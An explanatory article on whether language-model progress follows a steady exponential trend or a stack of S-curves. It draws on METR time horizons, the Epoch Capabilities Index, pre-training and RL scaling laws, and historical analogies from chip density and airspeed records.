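# Is progress in language models a steady trend or a stack of S-curves, and what would show a new paradigm?

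## What is the dispute about?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, whose measured abilities have risen steeply since 2019. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, though the uncertainty range is 5 to 66 hours.

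Forecasters disagree about how to extrapolate from such numbers. Some fit a line to the past measurements and extend it. Others see a stack of S-curves, one for each method researchers have found, and expect progress to flatten when the latest method stops producing gains, unless someone finds another. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of people using the same chart to answer different questions.

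### The exponential and the S-curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. With a starting value A and a growth rate r, its value at time t is

y(t) = A · exp(r·t)

and it doubles every 0.69/r units of time. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log y(t) = log A + r·t

which is the equation of a straight line with slope r. This is why charts of AI progress often have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value: 1 minute, 10 minutes, 100 minutes. A straight line on that axis means exponential growth, and an upward bend means something faster. A downward bend means something slower, but it does not by itself reveal a limit. A quantity that gains the same amount every year for ever also bends downward on a logarithmic axis.

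The S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out nearly exponential and later levels off. Its usual formula is the logistic curve:

y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(t − t0)/s))

Here K is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never passes; t0 is the inflection point, when the curve rises fastest; and s sets how stretched out the curve is. Well before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is so much larger than the 1 that the formula is close to K · exp((t − t0)/s), an ordinary exponential. At t0 the denominator equals 2, so the curve is at half its ceiling. After that, the exponential term shrinks towards zero and y approaches K. Epidemics roughly follow this pattern. Cases multiply while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, then grow more slowly as fewer people are left to infect.

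The formula also shows how late the slowdown becomes visible. The proportional growth rate of a logistic curve is (1/s)(1 − y/K), so the curve still grows at 99% of its original rate when it reaches 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% when it reaches 10%. At that point, an exponential extrapolated from the early stretch would be only about 11% too high. At the inflection point, it would be twice as high as the S-curve, which has less than one doubling left.

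### How developers train a language model

The stages of training matter to the dispute because each may have its own S-curve. Almost all current language models use the transformer, a 2017 design for neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and adjusts those strengths, called parameters, until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

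After pre-training, a model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. Developers therefore have people compare answers, then train the model further to make the preferred kind more likely. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turned text predictors into usable chatbots in 2022.

A later stage of training applies reinforcement learning (RL) to problems in mathematics, programming and similar fields. The model tries a task, a checker scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Models that have had enough of this training write out intermediate steps before they answer, and are known as reasoning models. OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024. Reasoning models let developers use more computing power when the model answers, as well as during training, because the model can write a longer chain of steps for a harder question.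 RL suits tasks whose answers a computer can check. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes this limitation in a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Whether RL for reasoning was a new paradigm depends on what the word means. Here a paradigm is a method that opens a new way to turn resources into capability, rather than a refinement of an existing one, and RL for reasoning has a good claim to be one. Many critics of language models mean a larger change. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander pictures the methods as a family tree, with neural networks near the root, then modern deep learning (training networks with many layers, which he dates to 2010), then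 the transformer, then RLHF and reasoning. Someone who says AI needs a new paradigm must also say how far back the new branch has to start, because replacing the transformer is a much bigger change than adding another training stage on top of it.

### Two yardsticks

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, is poorly suited to plotting progress over many years because scores cannot pass 100%. When the best models all score close to that, the test no longer separates them, which is called saturation. Most of the debate relies on two measures designed to last longer.

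One measure is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes with 50% probability, measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI model then attempts each task six times. Its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the model's time horizon.

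A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In METR's original data, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same long-run doubling time, but a shorter one of 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026). By May the best models were near the limit of what the larger set could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026),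 added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

The other yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, using the models that have taken several of them to work out which tests are harder. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

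expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The puzzle test ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model's ECI goes from 140 to 150, its expected score climbs from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

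Steady progress looks different on the two measures. On the time horizon, it is exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. On the ECI, it is a fixed number of points per year, which makes a straight line on an ordinary axis. Both methods also use a logistic curve, which can confuse newcomers. METR's curve has task length on its horizontal axis, and Epoch AI's has the gap between capability and difficulty. Neither curve is plotted against time, so using them does not assume that progress will level off.

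### Compute, the calendar and the limits of a method

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to what went into it, which Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* lists as training data, parameters and compute. The formula does not include dates. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate a scaling law for practical use, which predicts how high a benchmark score a developer can expect to reach with a given budget of pre-training compute and current methods for the later stages. They fit a sigmoid to thousands of test results, with the logarithm of compute on the horizontal axis. They ask separately whether that relation remains stable as the field changes.

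A trendline plots progress against time, so it combines the effects of everything that changed over the period, including budgets, chips, data and methods. Suppose a scaling law says that a score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If developers multiply their compute by ten every two years, the score rises by 5 points a year. If funding becomes scarcer and the same increase takes four years, the trendline's slope halves, even though the scaling law has not changed. A better training method can raise the trendline without extra compute.

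A chart of the whole field may not show whether a particular method has a limit. Propeller aircraft could go only so fast, but the airspeed record kept rising because engineers moved on to jets. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h when, on Alexander's account, nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. Someone who correctly predicted the propeller's limits could still have been wrong by decades about when the record would stop rising.

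### The positions

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander defends extrapolating the trend. He grants that every exponential eventually turns into a sigmoid, but argues that this doesn't help predict when. In his view, the best forecast comes from understanding the process that drives the trend. He says forecasters who lack that understanding should assume that the trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, and that anyone who expects it to stop sooner should explain what will cause it to stop.

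Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, argue that growth may already be slowing. They fit a sigmoid to METR's data and find the inflection point in the past. They also propose a model in which a base ability and a reasoning ability each improve along their own curve. In this model, growth slows as both mature, and only a new breakthrough would restore the pace. Their stated aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

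Others doubt that language models are the right approach. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers them a dead end. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to start his own company, AMI, and build "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave and predict the results of actions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, to combine ideas from deep learning with something else. Alexander, who summarises both men's views, reads LeCun as more willing than Marcus to stay within deep learning.

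These positions conflict less directly than they seem to. Ge, Bastani and Bastani dispute the shape of a measured trend. LeCun and Marcus make a claim about what one family of methods can achieve. METR's line could rise for several more years without refuting them, because they don't deny that these methods can succeed at self-contained software tasks. LeCun could even be right about language models and Alexander right about the trend, if a successor arrives at about the time the old method stops producing gains, as Alexander expects.

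### How every exponential can end while the trend holds for years

In the early part of a logistic curve, the ceiling K and the inflection point t0 affect the data only through the combination K · exp(−t0/s), where s is the curve's time scale. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection point one doubling time later therefore leaves the early measurements unchanged.

Of two hypothetical S-curves for the time horizon, one levels off at tasks that take a working month (about 167 hours), and the other at tasks about a thousand times longer (some 85 years of one person's work). If the curves start out together, they are still within about 11% of each other when the horizon reaches 16 hours. But the second reaches its inflection point ten doublings after the first, which is nearly six years later if the horizon doubles every seven months and about three and a half years later if it doubles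 every 131 days.

The remark that every exponential ends is true of both curves. The forecast that the trend will hold for years could also be true of the second, so a person could make both statements without contradicting herself. The disagreement is over K and t0, or the level at which progress flattens and when it does. A ceiling at one day would reassure someone worried about systems that can do a month of skilled work unaided, but a ceiling at 85 years would not, even though the curve would be a sigmoid in either case.

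## How can many S-curves add up to a steady trend?

If one method starts to produce gains as another runs out of them, total progress may continue at nearly the same pace even though each method follows an S-curve and levels off. How steady the pace looks depends on how much the methods overlap in time.

### Steps that overlap

Suppose that each new method eventually multiplies a model's capability by the same factor, and gets there along an S-curve. Multiplying a quantity adds a fixed amount to its logarithm, so the logarithm of capability climbs a staircase with rounded steps:

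log y(t) = Σ h / (1 + exp(−(t − n·a)/w)), summed over the steps n = 1, 2, 3, …

Here h is the height of a step, a is the time between one inflection point and the next, and w is the time scale of a step (the s of the logistic formula above). A step needs about 4.4w to go from 10% to 90% of its height. The slope of the staircase is the speed of progress. It averages h/a, or one step per gap, and varies around that average:

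speed / average speed = (a/4w) · Σ sech²((t − n·a)/2w)

The function sech² is a symmetrical hump that equals 1 at its centre and falls towards 0 on both sides. Each step contributes one hump, centred on the step's inflection point. Narrow humps that are far apart leave valleys between them, which fill in as the humps get wider and overlap, and how far they fill in depends only on the ratio w/a.

| w/a | Time for a step to go from 10% to 90%, in gaps | Speed, relative to its average | Largest departure from a straight line, if each step is tenfold |
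|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 13% to 250% | a factor of 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 86% to 114% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 99.8% to 100.2% | under 0.1% |

At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the time horizon grows tenfold in about 23 months. If that growth came in tenfold steps with w/a = 0.1, the doubling time would swing between less than three months and more than four years. With w/a = 0.25, it would stay between about six and eight months, and with w/a = 0.5, it would vary by less than half a day either way. A fairly smooth line therefore doesn't require much overlap between steps. At w/a = 0.25, most of each step's rise takes only slightly longer than the interval between steps.

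Even the bumpiest of these staircases stays within a factor of about 1.5 of a straight line, and single measurements of the time horizon, such as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, can be much less precise than that. A smooth line on such a chart therefore does not rule out steps. Finding out how many advances the real trend contains requires looking at the history of the methods.

The example assumes that equal steps keep arriving at equal intervals. If they stop, it would be hard to foresee the slowdown from the earlier smooth trend. With w/a = 0.25, the speed is still 107% of its average at the inflection point of the last step, then falls to 43% half a gap later and 7% after a full gap. With 23-month gaps, growth would go from normal to nearly nothing in about two years.

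### A product of sigmoids

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the paper that places the inflection point of METR's trend in the past, prove a theorem about a related case. They treat overall capability as the product of k technologies, each of which follows its own sigmoid:

f(x) = σ(x − a) · σ(x − 2a) · … · σ(x − ka), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

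The variable x is time, in units that make every sigmoid's time scale equal to 1, and the gap a between inflection points is at least 2. The theorem bounds f in three stretches of time:

- Up to x = 0, f grows like exp(kx), an ordinary exponential with growth rate k.
- Between the inflection points, f is roughly exp(−(a/2)·(k − x/a)²).
- After the last inflection point, at x = ka, f stays between 1/4 and its ceiling of 1.

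The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is close to 1 well before the inflection point, 1/2 at it, and close to 0 well after. The slope of log f is the sum of k such terms, so it starts at k and falls by about one as each technology passes its inflection point. With five technologies, the growth rate goes from 5 to 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0. When the growth rate is 1, just before the last inflection point, the doubling time is about five times what it was at the start. On a logarithmic plot, the curve flattens from the first inflection point onward.

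Ge and colleagues describe this differently in words, calling the middle stretch "squared exponential growth" and writing that progress continues exponentially until the final inflection point. Growth like exp(x²) would bend upward on a logarithmic plot, but the minus sign in their approximation bends the curve downward. They also write that the base of the exponent decays during this stretch, which does match the formula.

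The bend occurs because a sigmoid grows exponentially from the outset. All k technologies in this product therefore improve at full speed from the beginning and then plateau one at a time, and no new technology ever arrives. This fits poorly with the intuition that Ge and colleagues offer for the model, in which a new technology sustains growth as an old one plateaus. To match that intuition, a factor has to stay near 1 until its technology appears and then climb, as 1 + g·σ(x − ia) does for some gain g. The logarithm of such a factor is a step of height log(1 + g), so the logarithm of their product is a staircase like the one in the worked example. The equation that Ge and colleagues fit to METR's data treats reasoning in this way, but the theorem does not use factors of this kind.

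The line stays straight only if steps of the same height keep coming at the same interval, or if taller steps make up for longer gaps. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade and that nobody has yet validated the assumption that technologies multiply each other's effects.

### Many small steps inside one model

Something similar may happen on a much smaller scale while a single model trains. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, roughly following a power law in which every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by the same fraction. But particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly.

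Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both facts. They supposed that knowledge comes in indivisible units, which they called quanta, and that a network has either learned a given unit or not. Networks learn the most frequently useful units first. The k-th unit matters for a share of predictions proportional to k^−(β+1), so a few units are useful almost everywhere and a great many are useful only rarely. A network that has learned the first n units still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs a later one, and adding up those cases gives

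L(n) − L(∞) ∝ Σ k^−(β+1) over all k > n, which is roughly n^−β / β

L(n) is the loss after n units, and L(∞) is the loss remaining after all of them. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network, and the avoidable loss falls as a power law in size with exponent β. The steps are far from equal, but the curve is smooth because each unit changes the average loss only slightly and the changes shrink gradually.

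Michaud and colleagues first built an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some common and some rare. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether a particular three out of 100 binary digits contained an odd number of ones. The network's loss on any one subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped suddenly, but its average loss over all 500 fell along a power law.

The results for real language were less tidy. The researchers tested seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. Loss fell by about 17% for each tenfold increase in size across the six smallest models, but the largest did not fit this trend. For some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but for most it improved at several, which the researchers attributed to predictions that draw on more than one unit. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions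 into groups that seemed to use the same parts of the network. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. This is weak support for the theory, and they conceded that a process that was smooth at every level might be the simpler explanation.

Later work has strengthened the case for hidden steps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split changes in the overall loss into changes for groups of similar examples, and found frequent breakthroughs that the average had hidden. In a larger test, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs and fitted a sigmoid to each token's loss over training. Each sigmoid's centre marks when the token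 was learned, and its slope is the same sech² hump as in the worked example.

The humps had much the same shape whether a token was learned early or late, but their timing varied. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, roughly along a power law. Wang and colleagues then replaced every hump with one common shape, kept only the learning times, and recovered the slope of the overall loss curve. This worked whether they varied the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The loss on a given token also dropped at a similar moment in runs that started from different random settings, which is evidence against the concern, raised by Michaud and colleagues, that sharp drops might be noise. When Wang and colleagues gave a model more of the text whose tokens it was about to learn, its loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

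There is good evidence that many localised drops add up to the smooth loss curve, at least up to 6 billion parameters. There is less evidence that each drop corresponds to one indivisible skill. Wang and colleagues use the sigmoid as a convenient description, and a token is not a skill. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model treats skills as independent of one another. If some skills depend on others, one missing skill could delay several that build on it, and the drops would bunch together.

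A new method can also be a real advance without causing a visible kink in the average loss. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) presents a network design that can solve certain artificial problems that a standard transformer cannot. The paper uses the quantization model to explain why this all-or-nothing difference would still appear as a smooth improvement in loss during ordinary training.

### Chips and aircraft

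Moore's law is the best-known example of a long exponential trend in technology. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a leading chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the following decades of growth as many S-curves laid on top of one another, one for each innovation.

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked for S-curves in the density of chips made by Intel and its forerunner Fairchild. They used the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013 and counted transistors per square millimetre, because transistor counts per chip had grown partly through larger chips. They found six waves. In each, density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for three years or more. They tentatively link the waves to inventions including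 the flat transistor that Fairchild developed in 1959, the silicon gate around 1970 and the use of deep-ultraviolet lasers to print circuits in the 1990s.

The six-wave model fitted better than an exponential with one change of slope, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameters. This result is tentative because the procedure used to pick out the waves favoured flat stretches, and the series covers essentially one line of companies. The industry as a whole could have looked smoother if rivals' steps came at other times. The waves were on average about eight years apart and took about six years each, so they overlapped less than in the w/a = 0.25 case above, yet people drew a straight line through such data for half a century.

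The trend also slowed. In the exponential fit, density doubled every 17 months until the early 1970s and every 33 months after that, even though successors kept arriving.

Money helps explain why new waves of chip improvement arrived at all. Chipmakers used Moore's law to plan their research, as *The real cost of sequencing* notes, so they set a date and a budget for the next step before anyone had invented it. The steps also became more expensive. According to Rock's law, another rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Burg and Ausubel suggest that smaller transistors multiplied the market for chips, and that the flat years let manufacturers recover their spending before paying for the next wave. In 2021, Burg and Ausubel guessed that one or two more waves remained, a projection they called speculative.

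The official airspeed record rose through a stack of S-curves but stopped rising in 1976. Propeller aircraft raised it from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in 1939, doubling it about every eight years. Jets raised it to 3,530 km/h by 1976, but doubled it only about every 17 years. As with chips, the line on a logarithmic axis became less steep while new technologies were still arriving.

On an ordinary axis, the same history looks like an acceleration. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds that the record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour per year before 1956, and by 129 per year from then until 1965. One flight in 1956, by the British jet Fairey Delta 2, raised the record by as much as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. A forecast that extended the faster trend would have been far too high, because the record rose only 6% between 1965 and 1976 and nobody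 has broken it since.

Faster flight was physically possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched in midair from a larger aircraft, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA vehicle, the X-43A, reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. Neither counts towards a record for crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. Engineers knew how to go faster, but no customer wanted a faster crewed aircraft that could take off from a runway, which fits the account on Astral Codex Ten. The aircraft that set the 1976 record, the SR-71, was a spy plane, and Lockheed built only 32 of them. Sales on that scale could not fund a successor the way chip sales funded denser chips.

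## Do returns to computing power flatten within a single method?

To look for the limits of a single method, researchers can keep the method fixed and plot performance against compute instead of time.

### What ten times more pre-training buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss fell as a power law in compute:

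L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

Using ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is an 11% reduction regardless of the starting amount of compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from this trend at the top of their range, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the formula, which they fitted to more than 400 models:

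L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6·N·D operations. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase N and D in equal proportion, and tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

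In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit has a floor of E = 1.82, with α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, and puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.974. Ten times the compute, divided evenly between model size and data, would lower that to 1.921, and a hundred times would lower it to 1.886. The first tenfold increase removes 0.053 and the second only 0.035. The first cuts total loss by under 3%, but it removes a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that part takes about 50 times the compute.

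Unlike an S-curve, a power law has no inflection point, and its returns diminish from the start. Pre-training had diminishing returns in 2020, just as it does now, so their presence doesn't show when a slowdown began.

The height of the floor is also less certain than the formula suggests. The original fit had E = 1.69, which puts Chinchilla 0.23 above the floor, while the corrected fit puts it 0.16 above. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that the floor and the curve's shape are one adjustable quantity, so a fitted floor does not measure the true one. A shortage of another resource can also create a floor. In the formula proposed in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), a fixed amount of text sets a minimum loss above E that more text can lower but more compute cannot.

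### Smooth loss, S-shaped scores

Few people care about the loss for its own sake, and test scores can improve unevenly even when the loss falls steadily. Suppose a question has one acceptable answer, 20 tokens long, and the model gets credit only if every token is right. If its average loss on those tokens is ℓ, it produces the whole answer with probability exp(−20ℓ). If ℓ halves with every tenfold increase in compute, from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125, the success rate rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37%, 61% and 78%. The score barely moves at first, then climbs quickly, then slows down as it nears 100%.

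Meta's forecasts for its Llama 3 models relied on this relationship. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same two-step method. One formula predicts the loss on a task from model size and data, and a sigmoid then converts the loss into accuracy. The second step is weaker because, according to the review of earlier work in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), loss reliably predicts average scores over many tasks, but scores on single tasks are much noisier, and two models with identical loss can differ in accuracy.

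Sigmoids fitted directly to scores can also predict poorly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, from an earlier part of its training. The typical error was 13 percentage points for a curve based on the loss and 7 for a sigmoid. Using a smoother, task-specific substitute for accuracy reduced the error to 2 points.

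### Broken scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible formula. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, a power law without a floor is a straight line. Their curve is a chain of such lines with rounded corners, which they call breaks:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ), multiplied over the breaks i = 1, …, n

Here x is the resource, such as compute or data, and y is the measure of performance, such as an error rate. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the overall scale, and c₀ is the steepness of the first line. Each break has a location dᵢ, a change in steepness cᵢ and a width fᵢ, and a small fᵢ makes a sharp corner. With no breaks, the formula reduces to a power law with a floor.

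An S-curve in the logarithm of x is also a special case of a broken scaling law, with one break, a flat first line (c₀ = 0) and c₁·f₁ = 1. The last condition is a weakness because it forces the curve to approach its limit at the same rate at which it left its starting level. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to the early rise has therefore already assumed how it will level off. Nothing about neural networks guarantees this symmetry, and a broken scaling law lets the two rates differ.

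Caballero and colleagues fitted their formula and four older ones to the smaller-scale results on a set of public benchmarks, then tested how well each predicted the larger-scale results. Theirs was the most accurate on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The rival closest to a sigmoid, a generalised version with adjustable asymmetry, was the most accurate on 14% of the image tasks and none of the language tasks. This is good evidence against treating an S-curve as the default, though it concerns how errors fall with more training data, not how the best models improve over the years.

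With enough breaks, the flexible formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit proves little. It also cannot predict a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues showed this second limit with a small transformer learning to add four-digit numbers. Its improvement suddenly steepened at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the rest of the curve only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a noiseless simulation, they needed data from about 415 examples, practically at the break.

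### Reinforcement learning: a higher ceiling or a faster climb

RL for reasoning has produced clearer plateaus than pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the subject. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, and tracked its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training set. They fitted

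R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R₀ is the starting pass rate and A the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply it climbs.

Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half and put the ceiling at 64.5%. A power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 100%, while the actual run was levelling off near 65%. The sigmoid did well here, unlike in the benchmark results of Caballero and colleagues. By the fitted values, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so ten times more compute could add only the last 2%.

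That ceiling belongs to a particular model, set of problems and training recipe. Khatri and colleagues raised it in several ways:

| Setting | GPU-hours to half of the gain | Ceiling (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version of their recipe | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 71.0% |

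Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 2 points for the ceiling. Longer answers and larger batches each slowed improvement by a factor of more than four, so a researcher who stopped early would have rejected them. The larger model passed the small model's final performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

Other choices mainly affected how fast the model improved. Khatri and colleagues reached a similar ceiling faster by having some chips generate new answers continuously while others updated the model. Different ways of averaging the loss or rescaling the rewards also made little difference to the ceiling.

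The same change can raise the ceiling in one recipe and mostly affect speed in another. In early tests, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a different loss function (the formula that turns rewards into adjustments) also raised it by a large margin. But when Khatri and colleagues took their finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, nearly every version reached the same ceiling to within the margin of error, including those without the precise arithmetic or the new loss function. The versions differed mostly in speed. Apparently, a change can raise the ceiling of a flawed recipe by removing an instability, but add little if other changes have already made the recipe stable.

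Work from 2026 suggests that many training runs never get near the plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the sigmoid with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + k · log(C/C_ref)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and k sets the gain. Both laws fitted the observed range almost perfectly. Extrapolations were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics and more erratic in programming and planning. A developer in this range would see steady gains from each tenfold increase in compute but could not reliably estimate the ceiling from the curve.

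The RL curve also depends on the amount of pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varies the compute for both stages and fits a scaling law for this effect. A plateau in one stage may therefore reflect too little compute in another.

### Letting a finished model work longer

Returns can also flatten for the compute a model uses when it answers. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems, meaning models that work through a task in many steps, on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scored their solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Making ten separate attempts and keeping the best gains exactly 400 points over a single attempt, because if all eleven are compared, the best is ten times as likely to be among the ten. The agents kept improving over the whole range, but beyond a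 certain length, continuing a session gained less than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and starting afresh became the better use of them.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that most general-purpose agents improved at first as they got more turns, then levelled off or got worse. One cause was the growing record of earlier steps, which interfered with the agents' reasoning and made them lose answers they had previously got right.

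These plateaus differ between models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured them for leading models on seven benchmarks. Newer generations usually scored higher at large token budgets because they could solve harder tasks.

### Did the boundaries stay put?

Zhang and colleagues' scaling law provides a direct test of whether ceilings shift as the field learns. For each of six benchmarks, a sigmoid curve marks the score that only the top 2% of openly available models exceeded at a given amount of pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether models from the next period stayed below that curve to the same extent. The periods ran from before July 2024 to March 2025, mostly in steps of three months.

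On four of the benchmarks, which test knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the boundary hardly moved, and the share of new models above it stayed within about 2 percentage points of the expected 2%. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the boundary kept rising. Zhang and colleagues later tested 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. The old boundaries still held for the best of these models, with exceptions mainly in mathematics, where newer models raised the boundary mostly at high compute, with little sign of a rise at lower compute.

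After pre-training alone, models were close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, but far below it in mathematics. This suggests that later training stages moved the boundary. However, the horizontal axis counts only pre-training compute, so some of the apparent gain from better methods may come from the compute developers used for RL.

A second estimate holds model size fixed instead of compute. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Newer models of the same size may have trained on far more text, and so used more compute, which could explain why the MMLU-Pro score rose although the boundary hardly moved at equal compute. In mathematics, the boundary moved even at equal compute.

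### From compute back to the calendar

Suppose that developers multiply their compute by the same factor every year, so that C = C₀·exp(g·t). Equal points for each tenfold increase then become equal points per year. The other two laws have simple counterparts in time as well:

- Under a power law with a floor, the loss above the floor shrinks by a constant percentage every year.
- Under the RL sigmoid, the score follows an ordinary logistic curve, with a time scale of 1/(g·B).

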